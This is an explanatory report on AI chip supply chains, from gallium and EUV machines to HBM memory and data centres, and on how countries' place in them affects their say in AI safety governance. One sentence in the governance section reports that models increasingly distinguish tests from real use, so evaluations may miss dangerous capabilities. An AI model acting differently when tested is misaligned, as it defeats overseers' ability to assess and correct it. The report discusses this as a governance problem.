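# AI hardware supply chains and who can shape AI safety

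## What chips have to do with AI safety

AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of these chips, and the world relies on one or a few firms for several steps of their production. A country may suffer the harms of advanced AI and still have no say in how developers test a system, who may use it, or whether they release it. Its place in the hardware supply chain helps determine whether it has a say. Market size, money and diplomatic standing also matter, and it is not obvious how much hardware adds to them.

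The harms also reach people outside the country where a developer works. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give this as a reason why even rival states might work together on AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. A country's exposure to harm depends little on its share of users, because a hospital in a country with few users could still be targeted by an attacker who uses AI to help with the code. Security analyses by AI companies indicate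 that malicious actors, some of them linked to states, already use AI tools in this way.

### Chips, compute and models

Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, all of which depend on skilled people.

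In training, a program passes large amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve predictions such as the next word of a sentence. The computation required grows with the number of weights and the amount of data. Further rounds of training then refine the model for particular tasks. In early 2024 these later rounds typically took much less computation than the first, but Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of recent improvement comes from them.

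Inference means running a finished model on an input to compute its output. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users has to produce answers all day. Sastry and colleagues judged that most of the world's AI compute went to inference. But Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and half for research and training.

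Nobody trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, on a handful of chips, because it would take too long. In October 2023 the US government ordered developers to notify it of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote four months later. An H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a single one would need some 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand of them would need about six days at that speed, but a good deal longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

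Current sites have well over a hundred thousand chips. According to *Colossus 2* (2026), an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of data centres, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee had the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. Its capital cost was $35.8 billion, and its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. For comparison, the whole city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The site has fewer physical processors than 1.1 million, because newer Nvidia chips each do more work than an H100. The figures in the owner's stock-market filing add up to at least 440,000. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's,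 then multiplying by the number of chips.

These numbers go out of date quickly because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Capacity also differs widely between countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, at roughly 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2. One site is a poor measure of a country's capacity, but China is one of the two leading AI powers, and most countries have no site as large as Horinger.

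### What safety governance consists of

Safety governance means the rules, tests, standards, inspections and agreements meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It is part of AI governance, which also covers issues such as copyright and privacy. Different people carry out different safety governance activities, but employees of the companies that build the models carry out most of them.

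Developers test their own models before release, and in 2025 several added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. A few governments also test models. Britain and the United States each have an institute that does this, and the two have run a joint testing exercise. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests by either developers or governments could miss a dangerous capability.

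Companies also write many of the standards used in practice. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations.

The 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government of large training runs and share their safety test results, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues judge that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law.

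Inspection is the least developed activity. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, but no international body has the right to enter a data centre and find out what is running there. Arms control offers a partial precedent. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed methods for verifying nuclear limits in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verifying AI commitments is among the safer kinds for rivals to share.

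That leaves international agreements between governments. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between affirming a shared intent and working together, both of which are called cooperation. At Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement of shared intent about how to develop and use AI, which left each government to decide whether to act on it. In the joint exercise of the British and American institutes, staff from both countries did the work together. The difference matters to a country that wants a say, because signing a statement of intent does not give its experts access to a model. The United States and China had cooperated little by early 2025. They held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

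Much of this activity takes place inside a small number of firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five US companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their compute from such owners. A government outside the United States that wants to influence the testing or release of a model usually has to work through a process that someone else runs.

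### Four degrees of participation

Countries with "a seat at the table" in AI safety governance can have very different amounts of influence, so it helps to separate their participation into four degrees.

A country is *informed* when it learns what others have found or decided. Any government can read the *International AI Safety Report* once it is published, and for many, reading it is their only involvement.

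It is *consulted* when others ask for its views but remain free to set them aside. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers to the same report, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The advisers give only technical feedback. The writers take up their comments "where appropriate" and keep full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

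A country has a *vote* when its choice counts towards the result by a fixed rule. On the international standards committee for AI, which ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission, each participating national organisation has one vote regardless of its country's size, and a sufficient majority can override any of them.

A country is *able to block* something when its refusal alone can stop it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of sensitive goods for export control, decides by consensus, so any member can keep a new item off the lists. A country can also block without belonging to any body, if it controls something that others need and cannot get elsewhere.

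A country can have more influence over one decision than another. Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore all nominate advisers to the safety report, and those advisers see the draft. In November 2026 the US government announced licence requirements for certain advanced computing goods bound for these three countries, Malaysia and Thailand. The rule would take effect on publication, which would also start a 60-day comment period. This procedure let the three governments comment on a decision about their own chip supply only after Washington had made it.

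### Two links between hardware and safety

Hardware could affect these decisions by providing leverage over what others may build and a way to see what they build. Sastry and colleagues argue that both are possible because chips are physical objects from few suppliers, so they can be counted, tracked and withheld, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost.

The US rule of November 2026 uses licences to control access to chips and customer checks to find out who is using them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, will require a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or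 certain other countries. BIS also expects exporters to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. These checks reveal the customer's identity but not the model the customer is training. An earlier rule, of January 2026, set similar conditions for chips sold to China. Its text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive, and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

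This leverage is legally uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and WilmerHale's client alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. A more basic doubt is whether a country that controls chips would ever use that control for safety. Sastry and colleagues describe the purpose of such controls as slowing rivals' technological, and especially military, progress. A government that can withhold chips could in principle demand safety tests in return for them, but it would have to want to, and the buyer would have to lack another supplier.

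Private researchers can already observe some AI computing capacity without any legal powers. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, building permits, company disclosures and visible cooling equipment. It estimates that about 80 per cent of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's database covered about 44 per cent of global AI compute by September 2026. This is good evidence that large sites are hard to hide, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can learn what happens inside them, since an image of cooling fans does not show whether a site is training a model or running a chatbot.

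Both links also weaken as models get smaller. The US order of 2023 set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and by early 2024 one model appeared to meet it. Ten H100s running at their peak rate would reach that figure in about two months. Ten chips are too few to find by satellite, and cutting off the supply of so few is hardly easier. Any influence a country gains from hardware is therefore mostly over frontier models and large-scale services.

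The two links may also belong to different countries. A state that hosts a large data centre could send inspectors into it even if it had no influence over who makes the chips. Another state, home to the only supplier of a vital component, could halt production without knowing anything about the models built with the chips.

To judge where a country stands, an analyst first traces the supply chain from minerals to data centres and finds the country's place in it. The analyst then measures how far the country depends on others, judges whether dependence in either direction can turn into control, and reads the rules on who may buy or rent chips. Whether chips can be used to check safety commitments is a technical question that needs to be tested separately. The remaining questions are more political, and include whose security a chip policy serves, who takes part in safety decisions, how countries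 without advanced chipmaking could gain influence, whether to include more of them, and what form an agreement could take.

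## Tracing the supply chain from minerals to data centres

The H100 is a convenient chip to trace because newer accelerators follow much the same route. Nvidia designs it in California, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor in Taiwan, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. The materials and machines come from a wider range of countries, and some of their suppliers are among the hardest to replace.

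### Minerals, gases and wafers

The processor starts as silicon. Refiners purify it until less than one atom in a billion is an impurity. Most refining for chips happens in Germany, the United States and Japan. Wafer makers then melt the silicon, pull out a single large crystal and slice it into wafers 300 millimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half the world's wafers. A newcomer could buy the furnaces, but chipmakers test a new supplier's wafers for a year or more, because a small flaw can ruin chips worth far more than the wafer.

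Other minerals go into the wiring and connections. Copper carries the current, a thin layer of tantalum stops the copper from leaking into the silicon, tungsten fills the contacts and tin goes into the solder. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein et al., 2026) describes tantalum, tin and tungsten as essential to chipmaking and calls them "conflict minerals" because of forced and child labour at some mines. Manufacturers also use gallium in power-supply chips and in some of the lasers that link servers, though not in the H100's processor.

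China produces about 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium and mines about four fifths of its tungsten. It is also the largest refiner of copper and tin. Ore is often refined abroad. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which chipmakers use in very thin layers around copper wiring, but China refines about three quarters of it. Setting up refining elsewhere can take years, even when the chemistry is familiar. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, so a new producer needs access to an alumina refinery, an extraction plant, and buyers who will pay more than the Chinese price.

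Chipmakers also need very pure gases. Helium cools the wafers, and the lasers in older lithography machines contain neon. Ukraine purified roughly half the world's chip-grade neon before Russia invaded in 2022, yet chipmakers kept their factories running by drawing on stockpiles, recycling the gas and finding other suppliers. A large market share therefore does not by itself create a chokepoint, which is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off.

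### Design and machines

Nvidia's engineers describe in code what the circuits should do. Software then turns the code into a layout of 80 billion transistors and checks it for errors. Three companies sell about three quarters of this design software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. The software has to match the factory's process exactly, so its makers work with chip manufacturers for years before production starts. A new software company would need the same confidential data from manufacturers, and customers willing to trust it with a design that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

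Nvidia's rivals in designing accelerators include AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China. A new designer would have to persuade programmers to move away from CUDA, the software they have used to program Nvidia's chips since 2007. Google has managed without CUDA, but it put its first AI chip into service in 2015 and had its own programmers to write for it. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD or Google still depends on TSMC, which makes all three companies' accelerators.

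Factories print the circuit pattern with lithography machines, which project light through or off a patterned plate onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Japanese firms make most of the coatings for the finest patterns. Those patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. An EUV machine produces the light by firing a laser at some 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and focuses it with mirrors because lenses would absorb it. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells these machines. It took about twenty years to go from early research to machines that could run in a factory.

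A chipmaker without EUV can repeat exposures on older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made AI chips for Huawei this way, but the extra steps raise costs and produce more defective chips. Factories also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the main suppliers.

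### Fabrication

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other firms design. It builds the H100 layer by layer in more than a thousand steps over about three months. About sixty of these large processors fit on one wafer.

TSMC had 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC 5.4 per cent. TSMC's lead is growing. Its share was 64.4 per cent in 2024 and 69.9 per cent in 2025, Chang and Huang (2026) reported in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*.

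One reason is the cost of catching up. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on factories, equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is more than four times SMIC's total sales in 2025. A newcomer with the same budget would still have to learn to run the machines. The share of working chips on each wafer starts low and rises as engineers find the causes of defects, which takes years of high-volume production. Even TSMC's profit margin fell in the third quarter, mainly because it was starting to expand production with its newest process.

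### Memory and the shortage of 2026

An accelerator spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. The chips are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. Manufacturers grind them thin, connect them with thousands of vertical wires and mount them on a base chip, which connects the stack to the processor.

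Only three companies supply HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea earned 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron of the United States 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Samsung has made DRAM for decades, yet its share was only 15 per cent a year earlier. It recovered partly by using a newer generation of DRAM than its competitors, which meant solving production problems that they had put off. A company with no experience of DRAM would find it much harder to catch up.

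HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factory space, and in 2026 there was not enough for both. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year before, while shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent. These figures imply that the average price had risen to about four and a half times its earlier level.

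Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the shortage will probably last at least until new factories open in 2028. SK hynix has already sold its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029, and Micron has sold at least $150 billion of future supply under multi-year contracts. Sellers now ask some customers to pay 25 to 30 per cent of the price in advance, or to share the cost of a new factory. These terms favour the largest AI companies. A government that wants a modest national computing centre may have to wait behind larger buyers even if it is legally allowed to buy accelerators.

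China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the most likely newcomer. It had 9 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that CXMT is pursuing a second Beijing factory, which would bring its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's. So far CXMT has grown mainly by selling ordinary DRAM to Chinese customers.

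### Packaging, assembly and installation

In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC sets the H100's processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do some of it, and Intel and Samsung have their own methods. A new packaging plant costs less than a new foundry, but a packaging mistake destroys a finished processor and several stacks of scarce memory, so customers are slow to change suppliers. The package needs an insulating film that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

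Manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then put the packaged chips into servers, typically eight H100s in each. They have plants in several countries, including Mexico and the United States. Assembly is easier to enter than any earlier step in manufacturing, though a newcomer still needs Nvidia's approval, experience with cooling, and enough cash to keep very expensive parts in stock.

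Installation takes land, cooling equipment, network cables and above all electricity. A large grid connection or transformer can take several years to get, so a country with spare power can move faster than one that has to build new capacity. The table summarises the steps. The shares for fabrication and memory are shares of quarterly revenue, and the others are approximate.

| Step | Leading firm | Country | Share | Nearest substitute |
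|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium refining | Chinalco and others | China | About 99% of raw gallium | Recycling; small producers elsewhere |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu | Japan | About half, together with SUMCO | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany) |
| Design software | Synopsys | United States | About three quarters, together with Cadence and Siemens EDA | Empyrean (China), for parts of the work |
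| Accelerator design | Nvidia | United States | More than half of AI computing power sold | Google, AMD, Amazon; Huawei in China |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | All | Repeated exposure on older machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of all foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China), at lower performance |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix | South Korea | 50%, Q2 2026 | Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) |
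| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most | ASE (Taiwan), Amkor and Intel (United States) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan | Largest of several | Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) |
| Installation | Five large US companies | United States | Over 70% of AI compute | Smaller cloud companies; state-backed sites |

### How production spread out

American companies started this dispersal in the early 1960s, when Fairchild Semiconductor opened a plant in Hong Kong where workers assembled chips for a fraction of Californian wages. Competitors opened plants in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, but kept design and fabrication at home. Then factories became so expensive that few firms could fill one with their own products. In 1987 Morris Chang founded TSMC, with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips, as a foundry, a company that makes chips only for other firms.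 This let engineers start a chip company without a factory, as Nvidia's founders did in 1993. A foundry with many customers could keep its machines busy and learn from every order, so the largest one extended its lead. AMD gave up its factories in 2009, and GlobalFoundries, which took them over, stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. As firms specialised, the supply chain spread over more countries, but fewer firms remained at each advanced step.

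### A map made from public documents

Following one chip reveals its physical inputs but few of the contracts and investments that connect the companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard et al., 2026) traces these connections on a large scale. It starts with 36 organisations that provide AI models, including OpenAI, Alibaba, Huawei and Nvidia. For each one, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news of deals and partnerships. A language model then read the pages and recorded which organisations had dealings with each other, and whether one supplied, owned or invested in the other. The resulting network, drawn from more than 13,000 documents, contains about 9,700 organisations.

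The researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail and found one error, where the model had marked an existing relationship as a proposed one. They could not check the other four, for reasons such as the page no longer existing. This is decent evidence that most of the recorded relationships are real, but the check could not reveal relationships that the search missed.

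Google had the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Cen and colleagues looked only at who supplies whom and ranked organisations by how far upstream they are, TSMC came first. Computing hardware was the most concentrated part of the network, with the best-connected tenth of companies holding about 86 per cent of the links.

To look for chokepoints, the researchers sorted the network into clusters of organisations with many partners in common, and counted how many partners each organisation had outside its own cluster. In hardware, Nvidia had 165, AMD had 48 and TSMC, in eighth place, had 27. This method finds well-connected companies, but a company can have many partners and still be easy to replace. AMD ranks above TSMC even though it could not make its accelerators without TSMC. ASML is not in the top ten. A sole supplier with a handful of customers makes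 few announcements, so it has few links in a network built from news. The ASML deal that the paper discusses in detail is its €1.3 billion investment in the French AI developer Mistral.

The choice of starting firms adds to this problem. None of the 36 is a foundry, a memory maker or a toolmaker, so the network is densest around model developers and sparser towards the factories and mines. Nvidia ranks high partly because it was on the starting list. The searches were in English and run from San Francisco, so they probably missed many suppliers that appear only in the Chinese, Japanese or Korean press.

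Private contracts are a harder gap to fill, because listing more firms would not reveal their terms. News reports often disagree even about prominent deals. In February 2026, some reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and others at about $20 billion. The public usually learns even less about how many chips a customer has reserved or who gets supplies first in a shortage. With memory sold out for years ahead, those terms may matter more to a country's access to AI hardware than whether a partnership exists.

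### Common mistakes

Even with good data, an analyst can misjudge a country's position by failing to record both the location and the owner of each factory. SK hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi, China, so counting factories by location alone attributes to China production that a South Korean company runs. Micron is American, but it plans to ship from a new plant in Taiwan by mid-2027 and to expand its HBM output with a packaging plant in Singapore, as 김 (2026) reported in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*. An earthquake could stop production at Micron's Taiwan plant, and the US government could give Micron orders about that plant.

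Another mistake is to stop at direct suppliers. Nvidia buys its processors from TSMC, which buys EUV machines from ASML, which gets the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Nobody else makes mirrors good enough. A list of Nvidia's direct suppliers would show Taiwan and South Korea but not the Netherlands or Germany. Further upstream, analysts may be unable to find out which countries a chemical depends on because its ingredients are secret. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite a 2020 study of semiconductor workplaces in which 33 per cent of the chemical products contained at least one ingredient that the supplier kept as a trade secret.

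Market shares for all chips can be a misleading guide to advanced ones. CXMT has 9 per cent of DRAM revenue, but SK hynix, Samsung and Micron account for practically all revenue from HBM, the memory used with AI chips. Because these shares measure revenue, they can also change with prices while factories produce the same amount. SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39 to 26 per cent in the year to mid-2026, even though its revenue more than tripled. Herald Business attributes the fall partly to long-term contracts, which kept SK hynix's prices down as market prices rose.

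SMIC's foundry revenue is almost level with Samsung's, but SMIC has no EUV machines and earns most of its revenue from older kinds of chip. Total foundry revenue also understates TSMC's lead in advanced chips. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 79 per cent of its wafer revenue from its four most advanced generations, according to Market Business News. If the proportion was similar in the second quarter, those generations brought in about $32 billion, compared with $3.26 billion for Samsung's entire foundry business. Even if every chip from Samsung's foundries were advanced, TSMC would have about 90 per cent of advanced production by revenue, excluding SMIC's small advanced output and the chips Intel makes for itself.

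## Measuring how dependent a country is

Production shares show how much the world relies on a few firms, but countries that use the same Nvidia chips can depend on others to very different degrees. One may own a data centre near its capital, while another rents time on machines in Virginia.

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu propose a three-level test of compute sovereignty, meaning how far a country controls the AI compute it depends on. The levels are how much AI compute is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors whose accelerators are in them. A country can do well at one level and badly at another. The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is on EU territory and belongs to a joint undertaking of European governments, but its 11,912 accelerators come from AMD, an American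 company.

Each level exposes a country to a different risk. If the data centre is abroad, the country's own inspectors and courts have little power over it. If the owner is foreign, another government can give it orders. If the chip vendor is foreign, its home government may be able to stop further deliveries, though the chips already installed will keep working.

The test leaves out who uses the compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not show who uses it, because customers can reach many systems remotely. A country could host a large data centre that a foreign developer has reserved entirely.

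### Two censuses of cloud computing

To find out which countries pass, Hawkins and colleagues examined nine public cloud companies, which rent computing power to anyone who pays. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Together, the nine have about 70 per cent of the global market. The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres that a customer can choose by location.

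ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training and nine had chips suited only to inference. The EU had 27 of the regions with accelerators, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

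Far fewer countries pass at the level of ownership. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI compute owned by a domestic company. This is partly because all nine companies studied come from those places, so Japan or India could not have passed, whatever its own firms had built. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add a meaningful amount of compute.

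Nvidia sold most of the accelerators. China has its own chip vendors, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

The same three researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reported an earlier census in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. It was carried out in October 2023 and left out the European companies. They counted 187 regions, 101 of them with Nvidia accelerators, and sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Seventeen countries had the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, which suit training, and the researchers called these countries the "Compute North". Thirteen had only the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for inference, and formed the "Compute South". All other countries were in the "Compute Desert".

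These names often don't match geography. India was in the Compute North and Switzerland was in the Compute South. Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, was also in the Compute South because its one cloud region offered only the V100. Finland was in the Compute Desert despite hosting the LUMI supercomputer, because the census covered only commercial clouds.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts about why the best chips were mostly in the United States. Several said that distance matters less for training than for inference. A voice assistant responds slowly if its server is far away, so companies spread inference chips around the world. But developers in other countries could train models in American cloud regions with little loss of performance, so cloud companies had little reason to build large training clusters elsewhere.

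The number of countries equipped for training rose from 17 to 24 between the two censuses, but this is not reliable evidence of a trend because the second census included three more companies. All three were European, which must account for some of the EU's rise from 11 regions to 27. China's count fell from 27 to 22, and Argentina, Chile and Peru, which each had one V100 region in 2023, no longer appeared. Companies may have withdrawn old chips, or the researchers may have counted differently.

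Neither census shows how many chips a region has, because cloud companies keep those numbers confidential. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) now collects similar data automatically, but the OECD's *AI compute* acknowledges the same gap. The OECD grades each site by its best chip, so a site with a few A100s gets the same top grade as one with thousands of newer B300s. Norway instead requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

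### National shares of compute

Customs records give a better idea of the quantity of compute than counts of cloud regions do. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The United States had only a fifth of the cloud regions with accelerators, so counting regions greatly understates its lead. The EU had slightly more regions than the United States, but it shares the remaining 18 per cent of compute with Britain, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

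China's share is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put China's share of the performance of known large clusters at 15 per cent in May 2025, and the United States' at about three quarters. A note by the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Counting by owner gives a lower share. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

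Smuggling could change that figure considerably. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, the Chinese-owned share rises from 5 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent.

### Two calculations

An analyst who knows the shares can calculate how concentrated a country's supply is. Suppose three suppliers provide 70, 20 and 10 per cent of its compute. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

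0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

On this index, a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal suppliers score 0.1. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 0.18 is highly concentrated. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, which in this case is just under two.

The index depends on what counts as a single supplier. If the two largest suppliers are American and the smallest is French, grouping them by nationality gives shares of 90 and 10 per cent and raises the index to 0.82. If all three rent out Nvidia chips, the index for chip vendors is 1. It therefore makes sense to calculate the index separately for location, owner and vendor.

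Epoch AI's location shares give an index of at least 0.53 for the world, close to the value in the invented example. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* attributes over 60 per cent of total compute to Nvidia's chips, and that share alone adds over 0.36 to the index for vendors. The index for vendors' nationality is close to 1, because Google and Amazon, which are also American, supply much of the rest.

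A high score is a warning, but it does not show how quickly a buyer could find a replacement. It also misses chips that arrive inside other goods. To count these, Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

The other calculation is for a country that can no longer buy chips. Its stock stays the same while the world's grows. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the country's share falls to 40 per cent (1/2.5) of its original level after one year and 16 per cent (1/2.5²) after two.

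A more recent growth estimate changes this only slightly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, which would leave a country with 38 per cent of its original share after one year and 15 per cent after two. A country that started with 2 per cent of the world's compute would have about 0.8 per cent and then 0.3 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that growth was faster in 2025, when the world's stock tripled. At that rate, the country would keep 33 per cent of its original share after one year and 11 per cent after two.

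Analysts need to use growth in the total stock here. Epoch AI also publishes a growth figure of 2.5-fold a year, but that is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which can grow at a different rate from the stock.

The loss would be greater for some uses, such as running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, based on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. At that rate, a frozen stock of chips would keep only 22 per cent of its former share after one year.

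A falling share matters most to a country that wants to train frontier models. A hospital could keep using the same chips to read scans, and better software might let it read more of them. The calculation also assumes that the country owns its chips, while a country that rents all its compute abroad could lose access in a day.

### Why the owner's nationality matters in law

States usually claim authority over a data centre because it is on their soil, which lawyers call the territorial principle. Under the nationality principle, a state can also regulate what its own citizens and companies do abroad. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt is therefore subject to demands from both Germany and the United States.

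The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets law enforcement agencies use warrants to obtain data held by American companies, wherever it is stored. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues think it may also apply abroad. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter ciphertalk, reports that Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee data sovereignty against US authorities, even for data stored in France.

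These laws cover data, so a warrant for a customer's files does not let a government stop a training run. But a government could apply the nationality principle more widely, for example by requiring its cloud companies to record large training runs in their foreign data centres.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many data centres this might affect, using public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, so they tended to run the more expensive ones. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share by value was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects and 5 per cent by value, though this is probably too low because information about China is scarce. Non-Chinese domestic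 operators accounted for 11 per cent by value.

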